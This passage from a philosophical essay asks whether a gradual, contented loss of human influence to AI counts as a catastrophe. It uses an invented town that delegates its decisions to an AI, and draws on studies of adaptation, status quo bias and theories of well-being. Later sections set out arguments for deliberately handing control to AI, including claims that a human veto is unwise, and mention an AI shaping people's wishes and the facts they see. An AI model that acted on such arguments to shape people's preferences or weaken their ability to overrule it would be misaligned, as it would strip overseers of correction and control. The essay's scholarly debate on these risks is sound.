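The test can also support delegation. Suppose that in year 0 a law is about to raise residents' influence from 100 to 110 by giving them new decisions, so they hand the AI the bus timetables to stay at 100. If the law is later repealed and they don't want the timetables back, they had a reason to delegate them even without the law.

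### How far people's choices follow what they already have

Bostrom and Ord cite a survey that closely resembles the town's situation. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of the group with the reliable supply preferred what they had, as did 58 per cent of the other group. Fewer than 6 per cent of either group chose what the other group had. Some of this preference for what they had may be sensible, since a household that has bought a generator has less reason to pay for a more reliable supply.

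In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that when Dan Weijers put this scenario to people, 84 per cent said they would not plug in. Many philosophers have taken such refusals to show that people care about living in the real world as well as about how life feels.

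In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked American students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could leave. When the story said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 87 per cent among those told they would wake up as prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they would wake up as rich artists in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes these choices partly to status quo bias and risk aversion.

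More of the students would have left if they had cared most about contact with reality, and far fewer would have left for an unknown life if they had simply wanted to keep what they had. Some of those who stayed may also have been thinking of friends they would lose, which would be a good reason to stay in any situation.

Weijers tried to separate these influences in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Removing distractions from Nozick's original story lowered the share of people who rejected the machine by 16 percentage points. Having people choose for a stranger lowered it by another 12, and telling the story so that neither life was the stranger's status quo lowered it by 12 more, to about 44 per cent. Only the last change directly targeted the status quo, and it accounts for less than a third of the total fall, though choosing for a stranger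 may also have loosened people's attachment to their own lives. Because opinion was so evenly divided, Weijers found no strong evidence either way on whether only experiences matter.

On this evidence, familiarity could partly explain both the later generation's preference for 20 and the earlier generation's preference for 100, but it probably doesn't fully explain either.

### An offer to return control

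A costless-exit offer lets people regain lost control without giving anything up. De Brigard's students responded to an imaginary version of this offer. A real one would apply Elster's test for adaptation, because residents would be free to take control back.

A refusal is informative only if residents have no other good reason to refuse. The offer would have to restore their skills, since people who know they would run the town badly may sensibly turn it down. It would also need a trial period, because someone born in year 20 has never seen a council decide anything. Nobody should lose income or companionship by accepting, and residents would have to be able to leave the arrangement together.

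Residents' answers also depend on what they would have to give up. If the buses ran just as well under the council, residents might take their influence back simply because they would lose nothing by it. If the buses ran worse, those who refused might be like the shopkeeper who wants a say but wants fast repairs more. The town could first offer to return control with no loss of service, then ask whether residents would still accept if repairs took a day longer, or a week. Their answers would show roughly how much they valued their influence.

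### Leaving alone and leaving together

People can want to leave an arrangement and still refuse to leave it alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participants at the same university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants deactivate together. The researchers planned to carry out some of the offers, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

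| Average answer among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| To quit when others have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| For everyone to quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average value users placed on TikTok fell by $79 between the first question and the last, and the value they placed on Instagram fell by $53. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish didn't exist.

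Many non-users also wanted the platforms gone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to have it shut down. Among users who wished they could shut a platform down but stayed on it, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The study found no such trap with navigation apps. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without them, so the answers about social media don't just reflect a general dislike of technology.

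The exact sums are uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to quit. They also thought there was only about a 45 per cent chance of the Instagram shutdown. But students who thought a shutdown more likely were more eager for it, so doubts about the shutdown probably led the study to underestimate the trap.

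A researcher who offered AI users the chance to stop one at a time could therefore badly misread their refusals. An accountant might refuse to give up AI alone for fear of losing clients to faster rivals, yet be delighted if the whole profession gave it up. For political influence, only a joint offer makes sense, because residents cannot individually take back their share of control over a council. But a joint offer would also affect people who want to keep using AI, just as two-fifths of the TikTok users apparently wanted to keep using TikTok.

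In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Afterwards they valued Facebook less than a comparison group did, and they went on using it less. People who haven't yet tried leaving may therefore exaggerate what they would lose, which is a good argument for a trial period. But four weeks is also long enough to start getting used to life without Facebook, so the later valuation isn't necessarily more accurate.

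### What people pay to decide for themselves

Some people want control because they expect to make better decisions, and some want it for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates these motives. Participants first set the terms on which they would be equally happy to decide for themselves or delegate. Each option amounted to a gamble with known prizes and odds, and participants later valued the same two gambles with no decision attached. Most valued the delegation gamble more highly, so they must have been giving up money to keep the decision when they treated the options as equal.

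In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), fifty people in London repeatedly chose between two shapes or paid a computer algorithm to choose for them, with its success rate and fee shown on screen. In half the rounds, a correct choice won £10. The correct shape was random, so people who chose for themselves could expect to win £5 a round. Delegating would have paid better in half the rounds, but people did so in only 29 per cent. On average, the algorithm had to offer an expected £8.15 before people were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves, so they were giving up £3.15 to keep control. In rounds where a wrong choice lost £10, they gave up £4.18.

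Overconfidence explains only part of this. People thought they chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, when the actual rate was 50 per cent, and allowing for that reduces the two figures to £2.50 and £3.53. They also judged quite accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests that they knew they were losing money.

People paid a surprising amount for the right to guess, even though it gave them no real influence over the result. They may have been paying for a feeling of control, which an AI could provide without giving anyone power. They had also spent the first half of the experiment choosing for themselves, so some of the premium may be reluctance to change. A reversed experiment would start with the algorithm making the choices and have people pay to take over.

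More recent experiments suggest that reluctance to delegate isn't mainly a dislike of machines. In two paid laboratory experiments reported in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), people decided whether to hand over hiring and forecasting decisions. They delegated too little to both AI and humans, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Hüholt (2026) also found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a person.

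People may prefer AI help that lets them make the final decision. In a negotiation experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44 per cent of participants preferred an AI adviser and only 19 per cent preferred an AI that negotiated for them, although having the AI negotiate produced the largest gains. Those who chose the adviser often said they wanted to stay in control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday tasks, reports that people may value doing an activity as well as its result. For this reason, someone might want to cook her own dinner but gladly let an AI check bus timetables for her.

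All these participants were used to making decisions, so they are more like residents in year 0 than in year 40. The method could still be useful if the town repeated it. Suppose residents would give up £30 a year to keep their vote on the budget in year 0, but only £3 to get it back in year 40. They may have learned that the vote was worth little, or stopped wanting it because it was gone. If people in a similar town that kept its vote would still give up £28 to keep it in year 40, the second explanation would look more likely.

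### When an adapted person says no

Suppose the town offers to return control on the best possible terms, and two people refuse: a librarian who has thought through the arguments, and a former councillor who stopped enjoying budget debates once the council lost its powers. If the councillor's preferences have fully adapted, he will refuse as firmly as the librarian does, even after a year back in his old seat.

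If people like him are as likely to refuse as people like her, a refusal is no evidence of which kind of person is refusing. The offer is more useful for identifying people who haven't adapted. The retired bus driver, who gave up campaigning but still wants a working council, would accept at once.

Acceptance is more informative than refusal, but it has a similar weakness. A 20-year-old who has never voted on anything would need lessons in how budgets work and some practice at arguing about them. If she then wanted to keep her vote, a defender of the AI could say that the lessons made her want it, just as critics say the AI made her content without it. The town could give some residents the lessons without the vote and see whether they wanted the vote too, but the lessons would still affect what residents thought of governing.

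The offer also becomes harder to make over time. In year 5 the town could hand the budget back for a trial year, because the officials who used to prepare it would still be around to help. By year 40 nobody could restore the skills quickly, so the town could only ask residents to imagine having them.

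## Whether an unnoticed and unregretted loss can be a catastrophe

Suppose a town's residents are content and every doubt about their contentment has been answered. They have seen the index fall from 100 to 20, they know how the AI shaped their wishes, and they have turned down a fair offer to take control back. The argument that their loss is not a catastrophe then rests on two premises about value. The first is that a change is a catastrophe only if it is bad for someone. The second is that a change is bad for people only if they mind it or would mind it.

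### What is good for a person

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds, as Parfit does in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains much more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if people get what they want. Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

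Even a hedonist should reject the premise that a loss harms people only if they mind it. Suppose a resident gets 70 points of pleasure from her life under the AI but would have got 75 under the council, because she would have made friends at the meetings. She is 5 points worse off, even if she wouldn't care when told. But a hedonist can't object to lost influence in itself, and comfort has risen so much in the town that most residents probably get more pleasure than they would have under the council.

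Desire theories of well-being give different answers depending on which desires count. If only present desires count, a resident who wants the council to set the budget, and wrongly thinks it still does, is worse off without noticing, while her neighbour, who no longer cares who sets it, has lost nothing. But present desires are a poor guide to how well a whole life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of an angry adolescent who momentarily wants to kill himself to spite his mother.

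Counting desires over a lifetime avoids this problem, but simply adding them up creates another. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction counts as a benefit. In the same way, twenty small wishes a day, prompted and granted by an AI assistant, could outweigh a person's lasting wish for a say in how their town is run.

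Parfit prefers to count only people's wishes about their lives as a whole. On this view the addict is worse off, because he would rather not be an addict whichever way his life goes. But a fully adapted resident would prefer self-government if the council had survived, and prefers delegation now that it hasn't. For such cases Parfit compares how strongly a person would prefer each life while living it. Someone can therefore be glad of her life throughout and still have missed a better one. The comparison needn't favour the council. On the scores used earlier, residents would rate the town at 80 if they kept the council and their values, and 83 if they delegated and their values changed.

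People's past wishes might also count. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) distinguishes wishes that people want fulfilled only if they still have them from wishes without that condition. A man who has wanted for years to skydive on his fortieth birthday has little reason to do it if he now dreads it. But wishes about one's own remains are meant to hold after death. A woman who spent thirty years building up the council may have wanted it to last whatever anyone later felt. If its survival was part of what she wanted her life to achieve, its loss could make her life less successful, even after her death.

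Under informed desire theories, how well off people are depends on what they would want if they knew the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, raised to be a monk, who turns down work outside the monastery because he has no idea what it would be like. His life might have gone better outside. A student whom AI has guided since birth could be in the same position. But if she learned the facts and still didn't care, these theories would give no reason to say she was worse off. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, points out that giving him caviar now would not benefit him, even if he would love it after training his palate. Similarly, giving the student a vote now might not benefit her, even if she could learn to value it.

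Only an objective list theory gives a straightforward reason to say that informed, contented residents are worse off. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity, and Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes political control. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither enjoy nor want is good for them. Some theorists compromise by saying that the items on the list benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. This compromise implies that residents who have adapted to losing their influence are no worse off without it.

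| Theory | Resident who hasn't noticed but would mind | Resident who knows and doesn't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Worse off if she would have been happier | Worse off if she would have been happier |
| Present desires | Worse off | No worse off |
| Lifetime desires | Worse off | Worse off if her earlier wishes count, or if she would have preferred the other life more strongly |
| Informed desires | Worse off | No worse off |
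| Objective list | Worse off if self-government is on the list | Worse off if self-government is on the list |

### Betrayal and the contented infant

In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that what you don't know can hurt you. He imagines a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but who never finds out. Nagel thinks this is a misfortune for the man. People are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and it would be odd to think it is bad only because the discovery makes them unhappy.

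Some desire theorists would disagree. Heathwood discusses a version of the theory on which only things that enter a person's awareness can benefit or harm her. This version avoids the odd conclusion that your life goes better when a stranger you once met recovers from an illness without your knowledge. But it implies that a spouse's secret affair does you no harm, which many people find hard to believe.

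Nagel may be right, but the betrayed man would mind if he knew. The example therefore supports the complaint of residents who think the council still decides, but not that of residents who know it doesn't and approve.

In Nagel's other, more challenging case, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian meets all his needs. He doesn't mind, and he can't start to mind while he stays in that condition. Nagel still calls it a "perfectly intelligible catastrophe" for the man himself, because we can compare his present state with the person he was and the person he could be now.

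This is a good counterexample to the premise about minding. A defender could reply that the man would have minded before the injury, but then the objections of people in year 0 would count too. Or the defender could insist that people's attitudes alone determine what harms them. A discussion of death in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people could reduce or remove the harm of death, or perhaps of anything, by changing their attitudes. Taken literally, this would mean that a murderer could make killing harmless by first teaching his victims not to mind dying.

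But the town's residents differ from the injured man in ways that weaken a critic's comparison. He can't think about his life or give a reason for liking it, while they can read the index, visit other towns and argue about what they find. In the original version of the essay, Nagel even doubted whether the man could still be said to exist, a doubt that doesn't apply to a resident who has stopped going to council meetings. The comparison becomes closer if residents lose both the power to change their situation and the judgment they need to assess it.

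### People who never had more influence

Nobody pities a three-month-old baby for having the same mental condition as the injured man. Someone born in year 40, after the decline has stopped, could say he is like the baby, since his influence has always been 20.

Whether the man born in year 40 has been harmed depends partly on what his situation is compared with. On a temporal account, people are harmed if they are worse off than they were before. On a counterfactual account, they are harmed if they are worse off than they would have been had some event not happened. If influence is good for people, a woman who was thirty in year 0 has lost 80 points compared with her own past. If other causes would have brought the index down to 70 anyway, as supposed earlier, her counterfactual loss is only 50. The man born in year 40 has lost nothing compared with his past, but if the town could have restored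 influence to 70 during his childhood and chose not to, he is 50 points worse off than he would have been if it had.

Nagel admits it is hard to say how possible an alternative must be before lacking it is a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, he writes, and wouldn't be one for a man if people were naturally blind. By the same reasoning, low influence might stop being a misfortune once it became the normal human condition, so gradual disempowerment would stop being bad if it went far enough.

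Nagel's remarks about death suggest that a loss can be bad even if it is normal or inevitable. If everybody had to die after six months of agony, inevitability wouldn't make the agony less unpleasant. If people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and as things are it may just be "a more widespread tragedy". Moles are also a poor comparison for people born in year 40, because no mole can learn to see well, while a person could learn to govern a town if anybody were left to teach them.

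LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) describes the counterfactual account as dominant and announces a new critique of it by the philosopher Adam Wingårdh. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) also rejects it. One problem is that the account treats missed benefits as harms. If Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs but tries them out and decides to keep them, the account implies that he has harmed Robin. It also overlooks harms that would have happened anyway. If Al breaks Tim's nose, and someone else would otherwise have broken it, the account implies that Al did not harm Tim. The second problem matters for AI because a firm that replaces its staff can often say that they would soon have lost their jobs to competition anyway.

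Unruh proposes that people are harmed if their well-being falls or if they are badly off, even if they always have been, like a patient born with a painful condition. If influence is part of well-being, losing it harmed the woman who was thirty in year 0. The man born in year 40 has been harmed only if having almost no say is bad in itself, as pain is, rather than just the absence of something good, like Robin's golf clubs. He has a good complaint if the system could ruin him. If it is benign and he has never wanted a say, it is hard to show that he is missing more than a benefit.

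His complaint is even harder to state if the loss is permanent. If restoring the council became impossible before he was conceived, no later decision could have given him more influence, and he would probably never have existed without the AI contract. On a counterfactual account of harm, the earlier a loss becomes irreversible, the fewer people it harms. This is a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe has to be bad for someone.

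### Worse without being worse for anyone

Nagel thinks that if there is a loss, someone must suffer it. He says Beethoven's childlessness might have been "a sad thing for the world", but it was no misfortune for the children Beethoven never had. But if something can be sad for the world without being bad for any particular person, an outcome might be catastrophic in the same way.

In discussing the non-identity problem, Parfit argued that an outcome could be worse even if nobody in it would otherwise have existed. Extinction is a more extreme case. If everybody freely stopped having children, no future person would exist to miss out, yet many people would think humanity had lost almost everything. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which focus on whether outcomes are better or worse for particular people.

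The premise that a catastrophe must be bad for someone is therefore doubtful, but rejecting it doesn't show that the town's loss is a catastrophe. Someone who thinks only well-being has value can agree that a future with worse lives is worse even if it is bad for no one. But on that view, if the contented residents' lives are as good as those of self-governing residents would be, the outcome is no worse, whoever lives in it.

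A critic could answer that self-government is valuable apart from anyone's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a world containing nothing but a Vermeer painting might have some value, though it would be good for nobody. Someone could admire a self-governing civilisation in this way, but it would be hard to ask people to give up better hospitals for that kind of value.

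### Definitions by lost potential

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, which for Bostrom means potential for "desirable future development". Neither definition requires anyone to notice the loss. Greaves likewise wants a permanent world dictatorship to count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody has evidence that it is permanent.

Greaves concludes that "potential" should mean the expected value of the future, which weights each possible future by its probability, rather than just the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. If a free world is worth 100 and the dictatorship 10, the best possible future is still worth 100, but the expected value is only about 11.

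Citing Ord, Kulveit and colleagues discuss a future in which AI activity takes up almost the whole economy. They call it "an enormous loss of human potential" even if people live no worse than today, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards goals it had chosen.

The obvious objection is that this assumes a view about what the potential was for. Suppose the whole world changed as the town did, and extinction scores 0. The world's value would fall from 80 to 48 by the earlier generation's weights, a 40 per cent loss, but rise from 55 to 83 by the later generation's. *Existential risk is badly named* objects that "desirable future development" could mean too many things, and suggests discussing extinction and collapse, which are bad on many moral theories, separately from futures that merely plateau or turn out flawed. A comfortable world with little human influence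 would at worst be a plateau or a flawed future.

People also disagree about whose potential counts. Bostrom writes of Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include AI systems, and Greaves reports that Ord means something similar by "humanity". Greaves accepts that, from an impartial point of view, replacing humans with other intelligent and sentient beings need not be a catastrophe. Humans could therefore lose all their influence while potential in this broad sense survived or even grew. To call that loss a catastrophe, Kulveit and colleagues need a narrower idea, the potential of human beings to pursue their own ends. Many people care about that narrower potential, but Bostrom's definition gives no reason to care about it.

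### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

The argument from lost correction does not depend on what influence is worth. If people can no longer notice that a system is going wrong, or can no longer change it, they are exposed to any later error. Residents who do not care about self-government still want clean water and good hospitals. If the AI started to neglect the hospitals in year 60, they would be worse off by their own standards and could do nothing about it.

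An AI could cause harm by changing or by staying the same while people change. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes systems that keep applying the values of 2026 after people's moral views have moved on. By 2050, people could be living under outdated values that they can neither perceive nor change. This is a conceptual argument, not a tested forecast, but a system that had fixed the moral views of 1850 in place would have been a serious problem by 1900.

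People have always had one crude safeguard against such errors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even societies that did appalling things relied on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy and a state that ran on AI might keep going even if they didn't meet those needs.

A small annual risk adds up to a large one if an arrangement is permanent. If the chance of a lasting failure is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 4 per cent over 40 years and 63 per cent over 1,000. These figures assume that the annual risk never falls. If it halved every century, the total chance would stay below about 19 per cent however long the arrangement lasted. Anyone who defends permanent delegation therefore needs to argue both that the risk is small today and that it will keep falling.

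This argument shows that the residents are in danger, but not that they are already badly off. A family can live below a weak dam for fifty years without a flood. The danger must also outweigh the risks of human control, since people who can correct a system can also break it. On the figures used earlier, an AI that nobody can correct would cause about 7 bad years in 40 if its yearly chance of failure were 1 per cent, and 0.8 if it were 0.1 per cent. If a council's own blunders would cause 3 bad years, residents would be safer with the council at the higher failure rate and with the AI at the lower one. They would usually do better still by letting the AI run things while keeping the ability to overrule it, so the argument supports keeping that ability but not having humans make every decision.

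If Greaves is right to measure potential by expected value, a large enough danger could still be a catastrophe before anybody suffers. Suppose the future is worth 100 if the AI never fails and 10 if it does. A 63 per cent chance of failure would reduce the future's expected value to about 43.

### When a loss deserves the word

Four conditions together would justify calling a loss of influence a catastrophe, whether or not anyone regrets it:

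- **Scale:** it affects all or most of humanity.
- **Permanence:** people have no realistic way back.
- **Depth:** people lose control over things they need, including the ability to correct serious errors.
- **Lack of informed consent:** the people who had the influence didn't knowingly agree to give it up.

An event can be terrible without meeting all four conditions. For example, Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all within a century, after which life returns to normal. But when a loss of influence meets only some of the conditions, a milder word than "catastrophe" is often more accurate.

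| Case | Scale | Permanence | Depth | No informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers forget how to navigate without GPS | Yes | Perhaps | No | Mostly |
| The Inughuit lose the kayak | No | No | Yes | Unknown |
| A nun takes lifelong vows of obedience | No | Usually | Yes | No |
| Governments let AI run everything in a two-year emergency | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| The invented town delegates its decisions | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
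| The whole world drifts into the town's position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole world votes for it after a full debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the whole world drifted into the town's position, the loss would meet all four conditions even if everyone were content. A defender's best argument would be that the loss isn't deep, because the AI is so reliable that people will never need to correct it. This argument would need strong evidence, because people who accepted it couldn't undo that choice if it turned out to be wrong.

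The informed vote is harder to classify. Nobody deceived the voters, and they may have had good reasons. But, as with the town's contract, they couldn't consent for people born later. And if we define catastrophe by how much potential is lost, consent makes no difference, since a species that voted unanimously to die out would still lose its future.

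## Objections from paternalism and status quo bias

Anyone who calls a contented world a catastrophe is overruling the judgment of the people who live in it. Outsiders have often dismissed the contentment of women and disabled people in this way, and they have often been wrong. People alarmed by the loss of human influence may also just be attached to the way things are now.

### Prisoners, dupes and women who bargain

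Ladefoged asked what right he had to correct a Dahalo father about his own language. The philosopher Uma Narayan took up a similar question in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), using the example of women of the Pirzada Sufi community in Old Delhi, who live largely secluded at home and veil in public. She thinks Western observers tend to imagine such a woman either as a prisoner, who would throw off the veil if she dared, or as a dupe, who has absorbed her community's rules so completely that she can't see anything wrong with them.

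The women Narayan describes know that seclusion has limited their education and their movements, and they say so. They also value the modesty and social standing that come with veiling, and they know what they would lose by stopping. No woman acting alone can separate these benefits from the restrictions, so each bargains for the best terms she can get. Narayan concludes that a state should respect the choices of any adult who has no serious mental impairment and isn't under outright coercion.

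A resident of the invented town might be making the same kind of bargain. She may know that she has lost her say over the budget and think that shorter queues at the clinic are worth it. A critic who tells her that the AI has shaped her thinking is treating her as a dupe. Narayan's argument is a reason not to interfere with her choice, but it doesn't show that the bundle is a good one. It also applies less to residents who never noticed the loss, because they can't have weighed it.

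### Whose testimony counts

Elizabeth Barnes makes the objection about disability. In a 1999 survey, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Non-disabled people often explain such answers away as adaptation. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes replies that this explanation works only for someone who already assumes that disability is bad. Without that assumption, it could discredit anybody's happiness. For example, a critic could say that a contented gay man had merely adjusted to life without a wife.

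Barnes thinks physical disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off, although it can make particular things harder and society can make it much worse. Her view goes further than Bruckner's defence of some adaptive preferences, and it fits well with Dorsey's doubt that adaptation is what makes the bad ones bad. It is a serious challenge when applied to the town, because people who grew up voting have never lived under the AI. It would be arrogant to assume that they understand the lives of the year 40 residents, who have lived under nothing else, better than those residents do.

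Critics can still doubt what residents say. Barnes objects to discounting testimony just because its content seems wrong, and in the town there might be independent reasons for doubt, such as a supplier who profits from residents' contentment or an AI that chooses most of the facts they see. These reasons would apply equally if residents were unhappy with human government and the AI had told them what to think of it.

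Barnes also distinguishes being disabled from being made disabled. Even if disability leaves people no worse off, she thinks it is usually wrong to disable someone without their consent, because it interferes with their life and forces a hard transition on them. A critic could similarly argue that the people of year 0 were entitled to refuse the town's way of life in year 40, even if that life is good for people born into it.

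The history of disability politics also gives the critic some support. Disabled activists in Berkeley, California, opened a Center for Independent Living in 1972 to run their own services instead of leaving decisions to professionals. The movement later adopted the slogan "nothing about us without us". Many of the people whose testimony others had ignored wanted a say as well as better care. The analogy between disability and lost influence is imperfect, since someone who uses a wheelchair can still campaign, vote and argue with a doctor who patronises her.

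### Questioning a preference without overruling it

Serene Khader tries to take the critic's concern seriously while respecting the residents' dignity. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), written with development workers in mind, she says that a preference deserves suspicion when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably change it if she thought it over and had better conditions.

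This definition does not imply that the person is irrational or lacks autonomy. A woman who eats only after the men of her family have finished may be making a shrewd trade for their support. A development worker who suspects that she is selling herself short has to talk to her to find out, and may find that the suspicion was a misunderstanding. Khader also wants people from many cultures to agree through discussion on a minimal account of basic flourishing.

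The town's residents clearly meet one of Khader's conditions, since they formed their preferences with few options. People dispute whether they could flourish without political influence. A costless-exit offer would partly test the remaining condition. If residents had a fair trial of control and still preferred the AI, a critic following Khader would have little reason left to suspect that preference.

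Judging that people are badly off is also very different from forcing them to change how they live. A doctor can tell a patient that smoking is bad for him without taking away his cigarettes. Someone who thinks the town has gone wrong could publish the influence index, keep a small council in working order, or campaign for a vote on the contract, all without forcing anyone to attend a meeting. Banning delegation outright would be much harder to defend.

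Even a ban need not be paternalistic, since paternalism means overriding people's judgment for their own good. Suppose 900 of the town's 1,000 adults are content and 100 want the council back. Restoring it for the sake of the 100 might mean slower repairs for the rest. That would be an ordinary political conflict between two groups, and the case for restoring the council would not depend on the 900 being deluded.

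Defenders of AI rule can be paternalistic too. If the reason for taking decisions away from people is that they would decide badly for themselves, AI rule overrides their judgment for their own good on an enormous scale.

### Reasons to keep what exists

Critics who allege status quo bias argue that people who value voting mostly do so because they grew up with it, and would feel no loss if history had gone differently. This objection doesn't depend on whether residents understand their lives. Under the reversal test, people who value voting are expected to explain why the present amount of human influence is the right one.

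G. A. Cohen, though a lifelong socialist, defended such attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who loves a painting loves that particular painting as well as its beauty, so swapping it for a slightly more beautiful one would still be a loss. People also value things because of their own history with them, which is why Cohen didn't want to replace a pencil eraser he had used for decades.

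Jacob Nebel applied this idea to the psychology of choice in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015). Economists usually treat a preference for the status quo as a mistake. Nebel argued that if rationality depends only on a person's own desires, nothing rules out a desire to keep what exists. If rationality also depends on what is really valuable, and Cohen is right that existing valuable things deserve some extra loyalty, the preference can be correct.

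Cohen's argument is a good answer to the charge that the council's defenders must be irrational. A town council with its own building, quarrels and traditions is the sort of thing he had in mind. But the argument applies more easily to particular things than to quantities, because it is hard to feel loyal to a quantity such as an index score of 100.

It also protects whatever happens to exist. Suppose the weighted average from earlier gives the later standpoint 60 per cent of the weight, so the self-governing town scores 65 and the delegated town 69. If existing arrangements get a bonus of 10 per cent, the self-governing town leads by 71.5 to 69 in year 0 and should keep its council and refuse the contract. By year 40 the delegated town gets the bonus instead, so it leads by about 76 to 65 and should keep the contract.

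Slow change weakens the defence further. A conservative who defends only what exists will defend 60 points of influence in year 20 and 22 in year 39. Cohen could say that people should regret what they have lost, but a revived council would be a new institution with the old one's name, and his argument gives little reason to create one.

Cohen also did not extend his conservatism to injustice. Someone who thinks humans govern very unjustly, for example in how they treat animals, can accept everything he says about paintings and still want to replace human government. Some supporters of handover hold roughly this view.

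### The case for handing over on purpose

Most of the contented people discussed so far became content after losing influence. Supporters of handover approve before it happens, because they want to deliberately transfer ultimate decision-making to AI that they believe is well-intentioned. They and their opponents debated it publicly in late 2026.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He treats government as a service that a better provider may run. People don't insist on running their own waterworks, and on this view they have no deeper reason to insist on running their own state. He describes several kinds of handover and, as Teslo reads him, favours one in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

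The comparison with a service suits bus timetables better than decisions about what a government is for, since people who agree about clean water can disagree bitterly about refugees or religion. Customers can complain to a regulator or switch suppliers, but the residents of a world run by a single AI could do neither unless the AI let them.

In June, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argued at greater length in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs that change their values through careful moral reasoning should make most high-stakes decisions. People have made terrible moral mistakes in nearly every society, so they are probably making some now, and wiser AIs would be more likely to notice them. The AIs would first have to show that they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy, willing to revise their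 values and competent at smaller tasks such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog expects the biggest benefits to go to digital minds, which could eventually vastly outnumber humans and which human governments might neglect or abuse. If so, the argument for handover isn't paternalistic, because handover would limit human power in order to protect others. One route to handover would be to give AIs political rights. With 10 million human voters and 990 million AI voters, humans would cast 1 per cent of the votes under rules that treat everyone equally. But anyone who can copy AIs could manufacture voters, so there would also have to be rules on who may create them. The argument also depends on digital minds having welfare, although Bentham's Bulldog thinks even a small chance of this matters because there could be so many of them.

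On disenfranchisement, the essay compares AI rulers with elected representatives, who already make most decisions for people, and suggests that democratic participation may matter only for its results. It also proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs direct resources farther away. Many people might be happy with it. The comparison with representatives is weaker, because voters can remove representatives, who also have to live under the laws they pass.

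Bentham's Bulldog thinks keeping a human veto over AI decisions would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Whether a veto is that unwise depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 major decisions and gets 990 right. If people veto 30 of the good ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones, the veto does more good than harm if a bad decision does more than six times as much damage as losing a good one. A government's worst mistakes can do far more than six times as much damage as its missed opportunities. Chess is different because everyone agrees on what winning means, and one lost game doesn't end the tournament.

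Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for humans to retake control. That would address much of the worry about losing the ability to correct mistakes, if people kept the skills to use it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that leaving power with humans can also be irreversible, because humans have locked in harmful institutions before. This is a fair point, but the two risks aren't equal, because people who keep control can still hand it over later.

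### No stable alternative

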